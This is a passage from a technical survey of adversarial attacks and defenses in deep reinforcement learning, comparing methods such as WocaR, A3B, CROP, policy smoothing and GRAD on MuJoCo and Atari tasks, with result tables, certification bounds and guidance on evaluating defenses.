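The first two terms compare an action's reward if the report is true with its average reward over the states that the belief $b$ considers possible. Suppose an action earns 1 if the report is true, but the belief assigns 30% probability to a state where it earns −10. The average is −2.3, so the error at this step is 3.3. The last term adds expected future errors. PPO then subtracts a multiple of the estimated error from the action's advantage, which steers the agent away from situations where a false report would greatly reduce its reward.

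A theorem bounds the gap between the substitute and the true error, but the bound is loose. It is proportional to $\Xi$, the largest total-variation distance between the next states expected from the report and the next reports expected from the belief. At $\gamma=0.99$, even a $\Xi$ of 0.01 allows a gap of 99% of the highest state value.

The belief depends on an assumption about the adversary's objective. One version, A2B, gives more weight to nearby states in which the agent would act very differently. The other, A3B, also accounts for whether the adversary would have chosen this report. For each possible true state, it takes the change in action that the report causes and divides it by the change that the strongest attack from that state would cause.

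Suppose the ratio is 0.9 for one state and 0.1 for another. A3B weights each state by the exponential of its ratio, so if these are the only two candidates, their probabilities are 69% and 31%. If the ratios lie between 0 and 1, no state can receive more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. The belief therefore only mildly favors some nearby states over others. The main version of A3B also ignores earlier reports, which Sun and Zheng use to rule states out.

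Both beliefs assume that the adversary tries to change the agent's action as much as possible. Near an edge, a slight change of direction may be enough for the adversary, and A3B would then give the true state too little weight. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the change in action measures the strength of an attack.

They trained five agents per method. Each cell gives the nominal return, then the return under PA-AD.

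| Task | PPO | RADIAL | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128, 167 | 3,737, 2,288 | 3,766, 2,580 |
| Walker2d | 5,002, 427 | 5,251, 3,703 | 5,341, 4,931 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,794, −388 | 4,724, 3,441 | 5,538, 4,478 |
| Ant | 5,620, −121 | 5,841, 2,567 | 5,580, 3,205 |

A3B outscored RADIAL under attack on all four tasks. A method called Protected outscored A3B on three of them, but it adapts by playing hundreds of complete episodes against the attacker, which a self-driving car could not safely do.

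The main comparison includes neither ATLA nor PA-ATLA, so it does not show whether A3B is better than alternating training. The attackers also trained for only 500 episodes, and a longer search over more settings might have lowered A3B's scores.

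## Bounding the worst case without training an adversary

An agent's score against a trained adversary depends on how well that adversary learned to attack. An alternative is to compute bounds on what any adversary could make the agent do. These bounds can be used to guide training and to prove that a trained agent's return stays above some level.

### A second critic for the worst case

In their 2022 paper, Liang and colleagues introduced WocaR (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which prepares an agent for planned attacks without training an attacker. It starts from the set of actions that false observations could induce in a state:

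$$\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s)=\{\pi(\hat s):\hat s\in B(s)\}$$

The worst-attack Bellman equation then defines the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if an adversary chooses from this set at every later step:

$$\underline Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\left[\min_{a'\in\mathcal A_{\text{adv}}(s')}\underline Q(s',a')\right]$$

The equation resembles the one Nie and colleagues use for altered actions, but here the set depends on how much the policy's output changes with its input. For a deterministic policy, the equation is the SA-MDP's worst-case equation written in terms of actions, so its solution is exact.

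Checking every observation within the perturbation budget is infeasible, so WocaR uses convex relaxation, as some smoothness penalties do, to compute a range for each network output. These ranges determine a relaxed set of actions that the adversary might induce. For a robot, the set contains every torque within the computed range. In a game, an action is excluded only if its highest possible score is below another action's lowest. In the Pong example used for RADIAL, moving down scores at most 3.8 and moving up scores at least 4.2, so the set contains only moving up and staying still.

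The relaxed set contains every action that the adversary can induce, and usually some that it cannot. The minimum over a larger set is never higher, so solving the equation with the relaxed set gives a lower bound on the true worst-case value. If the adversary can induce actions worth 10 and 6, but loose ranges also admit one worth 0, the equation uses 0 instead of 6.

WocaR trains a second critic network to estimate this solution, but the network's estimates may violate the bound. For torques, the algorithm searches for the minimum with 50 gradient steps, which may miss it and make the estimate too high. The paper is also inconsistent about how the ranges were computed. The algorithm uses interval bounds, but the experimental settings mention projected gradient descent, a search that could miss some of the actions an adversary can induce. During training, the critic's estimates followed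 the same trend as the returns under attack, but the two were on different scales, so the comparison does not show whether the estimates were lower than the returns.

PPO then favors actions with a high sum of the ordinary advantage and a multiple of the worst-attack value. A smoothness penalty also applies, with more weight in states where the choice of action matters more:

$$w(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

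In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle. (PPO has no ordinary $Q$ network, so the PPO version subtracts the lowest worst-attack value from the state's ordinary value.)

The second critic learns from experience the agent already collects. The table compares WocaR with PA-ATLA, which trains an adversary. The attacked return is the lowest return across random, MAD, RS, learned-adversary and PA-AD attacks.

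| Task | PA-ATLA, nominal | PA-ATLA, attacked | WocaR, nominal | WocaR, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,449 | 1,529 | 3,616 | 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 4,178 | 2,248 | 4,156 | 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,289 | 3,840 | 6,032 | 4,269 |
| Ant | 5,469 | 2,986 | 5,596 | 3,164 |

Liang and colleagues summarize the Walker2d result as 20% more worst-case reward with about half the samples and time. Their detailed figures are for Hopper, where WocaR took 2 million steps and 2.3 hours and PA-ATLA took 5 million steps and 5.2 hours. They report almost the same steps and hours for Walker2d. On Ant the reduction was smaller, from 10 million steps to 7.5 million.

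Each score comes from one agent, chosen from 30 for its middling performance, so the 6% lead on Ant could be luck. Removing the smoothness penalty lowered WocaR's performance, but Liang and colleagues conclude that training on the worst-attack value helped most.

The DQN version also scored highest under PA-AD on all four Atari games tested at a budget of 3/255, ahead of SA-DQN and RADIAL. But the attack still cut its score from 44,156 to 8,239 on RoadRunner and from 31.2 to 12.3 on Freeway.

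### Why a certified action is not a certified return

A certificate gives a proof about the worst case rather than an estimate of it. An action certificate proves that no perturbation within the budget can change the agent's action in a particular state. Interval bounds provide this certificate if the lower bound on the chosen action's score is above the upper bound on every other action's score.

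For Atari agents, researchers report an action certification rate, the share of steps in test episodes at which such a proof succeeds. If the game is deterministic and always starts the same way, a rate of 100% means that the adversary cannot change the return. It cannot alter the first action, so the second state is the same as without an attack, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

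Certifying the actions at 99.9% of steps proves almost nothing about the return. Suppose a robot walks along an edge for 1,000 steps and the proof fails at one. If a false reading turns the robot toward the drop at that step, it falls and loses all later reward. Even if it survives, it may enter states that the test episodes never visited, where its actions are uncertified.

A low rate does not prove that the agent is fragile either. In Pong, a changed action usually does no harm while the ball is moving away. Action certificates are also of little use for robots with continuous torques, because almost any change in the observation changes the torque slightly.

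### Proofs from random noise

Randomized smoothing, first developed for image classifiers, provides another kind of proof. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with random Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common label. A small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so their old and new distributions overlap heavily and the frequency of each label cannot change much.

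Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, applied this idea to DQN agents. At each step, the agent averages its scores over many noisy copies of the observation and takes the action with the highest average. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the best and second-best averages, rescaled so that the possible scores run from 0 to 1. The action cannot change if the perturbation's Euclidean length is below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right),$$

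where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $q_1=0.8$ and $q_2=0.6$, the certified radius $r$ is $0.29\sigma$. More noise increases the first factor, but it also tends to bring the two averages closer together.

Wu and colleagues certified agents from nine training methods. On Freeway, which remained playable with $\sigma$ as high as 1, RADIAL had the largest certified radii at every noise level. On Pong, SA-DQN with convex relaxation had the largest radii, but most agents needed $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the scores in the example give a radius of 0.29 on Freeway at $\sigma=1$, which is nearly enough to change every pixel of an 84-by-84 image by one brightness level. At $\sigma=0.03$, the radius is 0.009, enough to change a single pixel by about two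 levels.

### An adversary that adapts

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly, so individual actions may change. Their agent adds one random draw of noise to each observation and then acts as usual. The adversary has a single budget $B$ for the whole episode and can save it for critical moments:

$$\sqrt{\sum_t\lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2}\le B$$

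Here $\delta_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$.

The classifier proof does not carry over directly. Suppose an episode has two steps with fixed true observations. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise added to the first observation, so the adversary can shift the second observation up if that noise was high and down if it was low. The classifier proof requires that an attack only move the center of the noisy observations' joint Gaussian distribution, but this attack also changes the distribution's shape.

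The new proof removes this difficulty in four steps:

1. For any adversary that randomizes, some deterministic adversary does at least as much harm.
2. Once the history up to a late step is fixed, the deterministic adversary's perturbation at that step is fixed too, so the Gaussian comparison works there. The worst possible loss of probability depends only on the size of the remaining perturbation, not its direction.
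3. The proof can therefore move the remaining budget one step earlier without changing the worst case. Repeating this puts the whole budget into one coordinate of the first observation.
4. What remains is a comparison of two ordinary Gaussians whose centers are a distance $B$ apart.

If the agent wins with probability at least $p$ without an attack, it therefore wins under any allowed attack with probability at least

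$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\right).$$

| Wins without attack | $B=0.5\sigma$ | $B=\sigma$ | $B=2\sigma$ | $B=3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 61% | 24% | 4% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% | 63% | 25% |

For games with more than two possible scores, the method bounds the probability of exceeding each score and combines these bounds into a bound on the average score. The formula cannot be improved without assumptions about the task, because Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game that attains it.

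CROP gives a similar bound for an adversary limited to $\varepsilon$ at each step. Over $H$ steps, the total perturbation is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt H$. If this equals $\sigma$, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the returns without an attack. CROP's definitions treat the perturbations as a fixed sequence, but the policy-smoothing theorem gives the same bound for an adaptive adversary. CROP's bound on the average return is much looser. For an agent that wins 90% of the time, it guarantees a win rate of only 10% at this budget, compared with 61% in the table.

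### Searching every possible episode

For deterministic games, CROP also computes how large a perturbation must be in each state before the agent could choose its second-best action, then its third-best, and so on. At a given budget, it follows every action the agent could choose and builds a tree of all the episodes an adversary could cause. The lowest return in the tree is a certified lower bound on the agent's return at that budget, even if the adversary adapts. The calculation resembles WocaR's worst-attack equation, but it follows the real game instead of relying on a learned critic.

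The tree can grow very quickly. If two actions are possible at each of 20 steps, it may contain about a million episodes, although pruning and reusing earlier results reduce the work. The proof also covers only one deterministic game from one starting state. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent could solve a deterministic Atari game by memorizing a winning sequence and ignoring the screen, so they tested on versions in which the agent's actions sometimes repeat at random.

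### Certified and attacked returns

The return under an attack can only overestimate the true worst case, so a certified lower bound that equals this return is exact, apart from sampling error. Wu and colleagues found no gap between the tree search's bounds and the returns under gradient attacks over a wide range of budgets. On Freeway, the bounds for SA-DQN were tight even at large budgets. On Pong, the tree search certified a nonzero return only with little noise and small perturbations. Some agents had equal returns under attack but very different certificates, so attacks alone would not have revealed the difference.

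Policy smoothing left a larger gap between the certified return and the return under attack. On CartPole and a version of Pong that ends after one point, the certified return of the smoothed agents was higher than the actual return of undefended agents under attack, and the smoothed agents' actual return under attack was much higher still. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificate was loose or the attack was weak, since an attacker cannot predict the noise that the agent will draw.

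The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one side has 21 points. The formula allows for tasks where one early perturbation ruins all later rewards, but in Pong, losing a point barely affects the next one. The budget an attacker needs to lower the average score grows with the square root of the number of points played, while the amount of noise the agent can tolerate does not.

### The price of a certificate

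The usual Atari tests use budgets far larger than policy smoothing can certify. Changing every pixel by one brightness level moves an 84-by-84 image a Euclidean distance of 0.33, and doing this at every step of a 100-step episode moves the whole sequence of images 3.3. To guarantee a win rate of 50% for an agent that normally wins 90%, $\sigma$ would have to be about 2.6, which is more than twice the full range from black to white, and an agent could hardly find the ball in such noise.

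Each policy-smoothing certificate also requires 10,000 episodes and holds with 95% confidence. Running the episodes takes a little over an hour for one-point Pong and 11 to 13 hours for full Pong. The number of episodes also limits how strong the guarantee can be. Even if an agent wins all 10,000, we can conclude only that its win rate is at least 99.97%, and the guaranteed win rate falls to 50% at a budget of $3.4\sigma$.

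When the agent is in use, policy smoothing runs the network once per step, as an ordinary agent does, but the noise can lower the nominal return. Training with the same noise helps limit this loss. CROP's action certificates require many runs of the network at each step to average out the noise.

### Lower bounds for risk-averse agents

In *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) extend reward certificates from the average return to the entropic risk measure. They bound how far an attack can change the probability distribution over whole episodes. For example, if the absolute changes to the first observation add up to at most $B$, the total variation distance between the attacked and original distributions is at most $2\Phi(B/2\sigma)-1$. The lower bound is then the solution of a convex problem with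 two unknowns, which they estimate from episodes without an attack.

The derivation assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. Li and colleagues argue that this perturbation affects everything afterward, but an attack spread over many steps could still be stronger. The policy-smoothing theorem appears to cover such attacks, because it bounds how much any event's probability can change even if the adversary acts throughout the episode.

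Li and colleagues trained agents with different degrees of risk aversion on Lunar Lander (a simulated moon landing), CartPole and a machine-maintenance problem. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified bounds, including those on the ordinary average return, but too much risk aversion lowered them. In the maintenance problem, a risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, which they suggest makes it more likely to take the same action when a reading is wrong. An extremely cautious agent, however, wastes money on unnecessary repairs.

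The gains were clearest at large budgets, where the guarantees are weakest. On Lunar Lander, $\sigma$ was 0.05 and the budgets ranged up to 1. At a budget of 0.2, the formula already allows a total variation distance of 0.95, so the bound depends mostly on the policy's worst episodes. Risk-averse training improves those episodes, which probably explains much of its advantage. The experiments included no attacks, so they do not show whether agents with higher certified bounds would also earn more reward under attack.

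## How defended agents fare against stronger and different attacks

Defenses without a certificate rely on test scores as evidence. These scores are upper bounds on the true worst-case return, so they can fall whenever someone finds a stronger attack. They also apply only to the kind of attack tested, and an attacker may want something other than a low return.

### Three successive attacks at the same budget

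The RS attack appeared in 2020, and the learned-adversary attack and PA-AD followed in 2021. Sun and colleagues report returns under all three with the same perturbation budgets. Each cell below gives the returns under RS, the learned adversary and PA-AD, in that order. "ATLA" is the version with memory and the smoothness penalty.

| Task | No defense | SA-PPO | ATLA | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
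| Hopper | 794 / 636 / 160 | 1,130 / 1,076 / 856 | 2,244 / 1,772 / 1,232 | 3,002 / 1,529 / 2,521 |
| Walker2d | 1,336 / 1,086 / 804 | 3,808 / 2,908 / 1,042 | 3,239 / 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,966 / 3,450 / 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 489 / −660 / −356 | 3,283 / 3,028 / 2,512 | 4,806 / 5,058 / 2,576 | 5,226 / 4,872 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 268 / −872 / −2,580 | 3,412 / 2,511 / −1,296 | 4,136 / 3,765 / 220 | 4,124 / 3,694 / 2,986 |

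On Walker2d, SA-PPO's return exceeded the undefended agent's by 2,472 under RS, 1,822 under the learned adversary and only 238 under PA-AD. In the 2020 results, the smoothness penalty appeared to have nearly solved this task. On Ant, PA-AD made SA-PPO's return negative.

Adding the PA-AD attack to the tests reduced ATLA's lowest score on Walker2d from 3,239 to 1,224. On HalfCheetah, it cut ATLA's lead over SA-PPO in lowest score from 59% (4,806 against 3,028) to 3% (2,576 against 2,512), so most of ATLA's apparent advantage there came from the choice of attacks.

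PA-ATLA has the highest worst score on all four tasks, but it was trained against the newest attack in the table, which came after SA-PPO and ATLA.

### Retests with newly trained agents

In their December 2025 paper on the tension between optimality and robustness, Li and colleagues used the official code to retrain the defenses SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR. They trained 17 agents per method and reported the median agent. The table gives that agent's lowest return, and the attack that caused it, across six attacks (random, critic, MAD, RS, learned adversary and PA-AD).

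| Task | No defense | SA-PPO | RADIAL | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79 (learned) | 1,286 (PA-AD) | 993 (learned) | 1,171 (RS) |
| Walker2d | 336 (PA-AD) | 997 (PA-AD) | 426 (learned) | 1,064 (PA-AD) |
| HalfCheetah | −213 (learned) | 1,443 (learned) | 1,327 (RS) | 2,270 (learned) |
| Ant | −3,107 (PA-AD) | 2,355 (PA-AD) | 2,364 (learned) | 1,830 (PA-AD) |

All three defenses helped substantially on Ant, each raising the worst return by about 5,000 points or more. The defended agents kept between 44% and 54% of their nominal return.

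On Walker2d, little of the protection remains. SA-PPO and WocaR kept 20% and 25% of their nominal return, compared with 7% for the undefended agent. RADIAL's worst return was only 90 points above the undefended agent's, and its nominal return was much lower than that agent's (2,531 against 4,662). SA-PPO's return under attack averaged 997 with a standard deviation of 1,152 across episodes, so the attack probably made the walker fall early in many episodes and did much less harm in others.

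No attack was the strongest against all 16 agents in the table. PA-AD did the most harm to seven, the learned adversary to seven and RS to two. RS does not plan ahead, and an ideal learned adversary could copy whatever it does, so that adversary would do at least as much harm. The learned attackers had therefore not found the best attack on the two agents that RS harmed most, and a longer search might lower those agents' scores further.

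The learned adversary harmed RADIAL agents more than PA-AD did on all four tasks. PA-AD, as used here, finds the false observation with a single gradient step, whereas the learned adversary needs no gradients. RADIAL's training may make gradients a poor guide to larger changes in the policy's behavior, which would weaken PA-AD without protecting the agent equally well against other attacks. The study did not test this explanation.

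The retrained agents also differ greatly from the published ones. WocaR's worst returns were 42% to 61% below those in its own 2022 paper. SA-PPO improved on Ant, from −1,296 under PA-AD in the earlier tests to 2,355. Li and colleagues chose the best of five penalty weights for Ant, which may explain part of the change. They were also comparing these defenses with their own method, BARPO, and researchers often take less care with baselines than with their own methods. WocaR had the best published scores of the three defenses, but SA-PPO did better than WocaR on Hopper and Ant after retraining.

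### Perturbations that change slowly

The second limit that Liang and colleagues put on altered actions also applies to observations, where it describes a drifting sensor better than the usual budget does. It restricts how far the error $p_t$ may move between steps:

$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\varepsilon,\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon$$

With the usual $\bar\varepsilon=\varepsilon/5$, an error on Walker2d can change by only 0.01 per step. Above $2\varepsilon$ the second limit has no effect.

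One of their tests supports the earlier point that a restricted adversary can learn a more harmful attack. When they loosened the second limit on attacks against a WocaR agent, the agent's return rose. A slowly changing error keeps pushing the robot the same way, and the WocaR agent tended to fall to one side. Its scores under unrestricted attacks therefore overstated its robustness to them, because an unrestricted attacker could also use slowly changing errors.

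Their defense, GRAD, uses a method from game theory called policy space response oracles. It keeps a growing collection of agents and adversaries:

1. Run every agent against every adversary and record the average returns in a table.
2. Find an equilibrium of this table, meaning probabilities for the agents and for the adversaries that neither side could improve on alone.
3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn with those probabilities, and a new adversary against agents drawn in the same way.
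4. Add both to the collection and repeat.

In the earlier example of the robot in the wind, suppose the collection contains a robot that leans north, one that leans south, and the two winds. At equilibrium each wind blows half the time, so the next robot learns to stand upright. Both winds stay in the collection, so the robot cannot forget one while training against the other.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed length and the set of actions is finite. In the worst case, GRAD must first add every deterministic policy, which is infeasible for a robot. The proof also does not cover continuous torques.

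Each result comes from the agent with median robustness among ten trained per setting, tested against new attackers trained from scratch against it. Under slowly changing observation errors, GRAD's average return was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. On Humanoid, its return was 17% higher under ordinary action attacks and 40% higher under slowly changing ones. When one adversary slowly altered both observations and actions, GRAD led on every task by at least 10%.

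A further test applied the second limit to the average error over the past ten steps:

| Defense | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-ATLA | 2,334 | 2,137 | 3,669 | 2,689 | 1,573 |
| WocaR | 2,256 | 2,619 | 4,228 | 3,229 | 2,017 |
| GRAD | 2,869 | 3,134 | 4,439 | 3,617 | 2,736 |

GRAD's lead ranges from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid. However, it trained for 10 million steps on the three smaller tasks and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the alternating methods trained for only 2 million and 10 million, respectively. A fair test of the game-theoretic method would train every defense for the same number of steps. Training GRAD takes about 20 hours on one GPU for the smaller tasks and 40 for the larger ones.

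PA-ATLA's scores in this table are 4% to 10% below its published scores under ordinary PA-AD on the four tasks that both studies cover. The studies may not have tested the same agents, but this version of the attack seems to have exposed little new weakness in PA-ATLA.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extends training against slowly changing perturbations to constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent must also keep some quantity, such as the number of collisions, below a limit. The paper reports better robustness than existing methods across a variety of such tasks.

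### Attacks that steer behavior

An attacker may have a goal other than lowering the agent's return. Someone who can falsify a self-driving car's observations might want it to slow down at a particular crossing and cause congestion, or to drive past a particular shop. The car's reward might hardly change, so a defense that protects the return may not prevent either attack.

Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2026), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, study such attacks on simulated robot arms from the Meta-World benchmark. They group ten tasks into pairs of opposites, such as opening and closing a window. The attacker can change each standardized coordinate of the observation by up to 0.3 and tries to make an agent trained on one task perform its opposite.

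Their attack learns from 20 demonstrations of the behavior the attacker wants, though four demonstrations work almost as well. One network learns to distinguish the demonstrations from the agent's behavior under attack. A second network chooses the false observations and earns reward when the first classifies the agent's behavior as a demonstration. As with the learned-adversary attack, the attacker does not need the agent's weights, and in one version the attacker does not need to see the agent's actions either.

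The attack's success varied greatly between tasks. Under attack, an agent trained to open windows scored 4,036 at closing them, compared with 4,543 for a policy trained to close them, although the attacker never saw the agent's actions. The same attack on an agent trained to close windows led to a score of only 557 at opening them, compared with 4,508 for a policy trained to open them. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that the attack fails when the agent's usual movements differ too much from those the attacker wants.

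Planning also helped attackers here. An attacker that knew the agent's weights and the desired policy, but chose each false observation separately, reached only 1,666 on window closing.

The table shows the attacker's task score under the most successful of six attacks, so lower scores mean a more robust agent. The averages cover all ten tasks.

| Attacker's task | No defense | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR | SA-PPO | Time-discounted |
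|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,505 | 4,270 | 4,041 | 575 | 485 | 482 |
| Close drawer | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4,868 | 4,867 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open faucet | 3,031 | 4,383 | 2,358 | 3,012 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Pull handle | 4,268 | 532 | 512 | 33 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 3,229 | 2,849 | 2,453 | 1,687 | 765 | 1,282 |

Training against an adversary that lowers the return helped little on average, and on the faucet task it made ATLA's agent easier to steer than an undefended one. This makes sense because the training adversary had a different goal from the attacker. A smoothness penalty doesn't depend on the attacker's goal, because it limits how much false observations can change the agent's actions. SA-PPO, which uses such a penalty, scored 765 at the attacker's tasks, while undefended agents under random noise average 972, so the attacks on SA-PPO achieved almost nothing.

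### A penalty that fades over the episode

The last column of the table is the defense that Yamabe and colleagues propose. Their theorem bounds how much reward an attacker can gain, whatever behavior it rewards. In corrected form, the bound is

$$\text{gain}\le\frac{\sqrt2\,R}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbb E\left[\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot|\hat s_t)\big)\right]},$$

where $R$ is the attacker's largest reward per step and $\hat s_t$ is the false observation. The printed version is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1/(1-\gamma)}$, and a simple case contradicts it. Suppose that false observations raise the probability of one action from 0 to 1% at every step, and that the attacker receives 1 per step forever once the agent takes this action. At $\gamma=0.99$ the attacker gains about 50, but the printed bound allows only 14. The corrected bound is 142, which is true but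 useless, since no attacker could gain more than 100.

The error does not affect the idea the researchers take from the theorem, that changes of action matter more early in an episode. They multiply SA-PPO's penalty at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty's weight falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps and below 1% after 500, which leaves the agent freer to react sharply later in the episode.

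This defense achieved a higher nominal return than SA-PPO on all ten tasks, by 28% on average. The median gain was about 13%, and the average is higher because two tasks had gains above 80%. On nine tasks, the two defenses were about equally hard to steer.

The drawer task is the exception, although the paper's text describes both smoothing defenses as more robust on all tasks. The time-discounted agent closed the drawer almost perfectly for the attacker, while SA-PPO's agent resisted completely. The researchers link SA-PPO's resistance to its agent's poor performance at its own task, where it scored 2,156 without an attack, compared with 4,237 for the time-discounted agent.

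The theorem also assumes that the attacker discounts later rewards, which makes early steps matter more. An attacker who wants a car to stop at a particular place near the end of a long trip has no reason to discount later rewards.

Some certificates from the previous section also cover steering. An action certificate rules out any change of action, whatever the attacker's purpose. Policy smoothing bounds the probability of any outcome of the episode. If the attacker's preferred outcome normally has a probability of 1%, an attack with a total budget equal to the noise level $\sigma$ can raise it to at most 9%. A lower bound on the agent's return, however, gives no protection against an attacker whose goal leaves the return unchanged.

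### Changes that the budget does not describe

Ezgi Korkmaz found that SA-DQN and RADIAL agents can cope worse than undefended ones with changes in brightness, contrast or rotation. These changes are far outside the training budget. A slight camera tilt leaves the picture looking almost the same to a person, but it can change a pixel at the edge of a bright object by over 100 brightness levels, while a budget of 1/255 allows only one. Training on the small budget gives no reason to expect robustness to such a change, and Korkmaz's results suggest that it can even reduce it.

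The simulator's physics can change too. Liang and colleagues altered one physical property in each of three MuJoCo tasks and compared GRAD with robust natural actor-critic (RNAC), a method designed for uncertain dynamics. Each table cell gives the return with normal physics, then with altered physics. The RNAC cells show the version of RNAC that did better with altered physics.

| Change | RNAC | GRAD |
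|---|---|---|
| Hopper, stiffer leg joint | 3,502, 2,359 | 3,482, 2,692 |
| Walker2d, stiffer foot joint | 4,248, 4,129 | 4,359, 4,204 |
| HalfCheetah, limited back motor | 5,569, 1,143 | 6,047, 1,369 |

GRAD did slightly better each time, so training against an adversary did not make it worse at handling these changes. But both methods lost more than three quarters of their return when HalfCheetah's back motor had a smaller range. The figures do not include an undefended agent, so they do not show how much GRAD's training helped.

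*Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that agents retrained against one adversary withstood only that adversary and did poorly even under random errors, a weaker disturbance.

### How to test a defense

Attackers should be trained against the agent under test, as they were in the GRAD study, because an attacker trained against a different agent may miss the tested agent's weaknesses.

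A test should also run the strong attacks on several agents per method. Li and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues in 2021, ran the attacks that need less compute on every agent but trained attackers against only the median one, which may not be typical under the stronger attacks. Running every available attack on five agents per method would probably reveal more than running only the weaker attacks on 17.

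An agent's lowest score across attacks is a better measure of robustness than its average, because an attacker would use the most harmful attack available. Sun and colleagues marked the agents with the highest average score over five attacks as the most robust. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than ATLA (3,259 to 3,178), but its lowest score is worse (1,042 to 1,224).

The number of successful attacks is also a poor measure of robustness. *Regret-Based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* found that attacks succeeded least often against RADIAL, but its performance dropped the most.

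The lowest score is also biased, because an attacker can reach it partly by luck. SA-PPO's return on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 1,152 over 50 episodes, so its average has a standard error of about 163. If a tester tried 200 equally good attackers with that much noise and reported the lowest average, that average would typically be about 450 too low. Rerunning the best attacker on new episodes removes this bias.

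Testers can also check whether their attackers have trained well enough. A larger budget or a looser limit should never raise the agent's return, but it did for the WocaR agent under slowly changing errors. An attacker that plans ahead should never do less harm than one that does not, but it did in two results from the retests by Li and colleagues. In such cases, the attackers need more training before testers can judge the defense.

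The hardest test is an adaptive attack, which exploits knowledge of how the defense works. The attackers that could see the belief-based agent's set of possible states did this. A comparable test of the time-discounted penalty would give the attacker a goal late in the episode, after the penalty has faded. For a defense trained with gradients, the test would include gradient-free attacks.

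## What robustness costs in unperturbed return

Most agents will seldom meet an attacker, so they will rarely benefit from a defense, but any loss of nominal return it causes will affect every episode. Published losses range from zero to about half of the nominal return, and some defenses increase it.

### The measured changes

The table shows the change in nominal return relative to the undefended PPO agents that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2021. The scores for PA-ATLA and WocaR come from the papers that introduced those methods.

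| Task | SA-PPO | ATLA | ATLA with memory and penalty | PA-ATLA | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | +17% | −19% | +4% | +9% | +14% |
| Walker2d | 0% | −30% | −14% | −7% | −7% |
| HalfCheetah | −49% | −24% | −13% | −12% | −15% |
| Ant | −25% | −14% | −6% | −4% | −2% |

The largest drop in unperturbed return was on HalfCheetah, from 7,117 to 3,632 with SA-PPO. On Humanoid, SA-PPO's smoothness penalty raised the return from 5,271 to 6,624 in the 2020 tests. Li and colleagues found a similar gain in December 2025, from 5,227 to 6,315, so the penalty probably helps agents learn Humanoid's difficult gait.

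The strength of the penalty also affects nominal return. With the heaviest penalty, SA-PPO scored 1,436 on Hopper, compared with 3,705 for the agent in the table.

Some of the loss under ATLA may come from the memory network. Undefended agents with memory scored 21% lower than those without it on HalfCheetah and 38% lower on Walker2d. ATLA with memory and the penalty scored higher than the undefended agents with memory, by 10% on HalfCheetah and 38% on Walker2d, although its longer training may have helped.

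The percentages also depend on which undefended agent is the baseline. When Li and colleagues retrained both methods on HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's return was 5% below PPO's, instead of 49% below. Compared with 2021, SA-PPO's return was higher, at 4,780, but PPO's was much lower, at 5,048.

Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur. In the 2021 tests on HalfCheetah, SA-PPO gave up 3,485 points without an attack and gained 3,688 under the worst one. It therefore has a higher average return than PPO only if attacks hit more than 49% of episodes. For ATLA with memory and the penalty, the threshold is 15%. (If a single fall would destroy the robot, average return is the wrong measure.)

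### Where the loss comes from

Some losses are unavoidable because the safer choice is worse when nothing goes wrong. A robot that takes the safe action worth 8 instead of the risky one worth 9 loses 1 unit of return whenever the nominal model is right, and no training method can recover that loss. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge, which a robust agent should avoid if there is a slightly longer route, accepting the small loss.

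An agent can also lose return by preparing for errors larger than any it will meet. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, a robust planner avoids the risky action. If the true success probability never differs from the nominal 0.9 by more than 0.05, the risky action is worth at least 8.5, so the planner gives up at least 0.5. A radius of 0.05 would remove this loss.

The remaining cause is failed optimization, where a better policy exists but training doesn't find it. The clearest sign is an agent that scores worse than another on the objective it was trained to maximize.

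### How worst-case training gets stuck

In the December 2025 study, worst-case training, which left out PPO's ordinary objective, reduced nominal return by 32% to 72%. On Humanoid, return fell even more, from 5,227 to 551.

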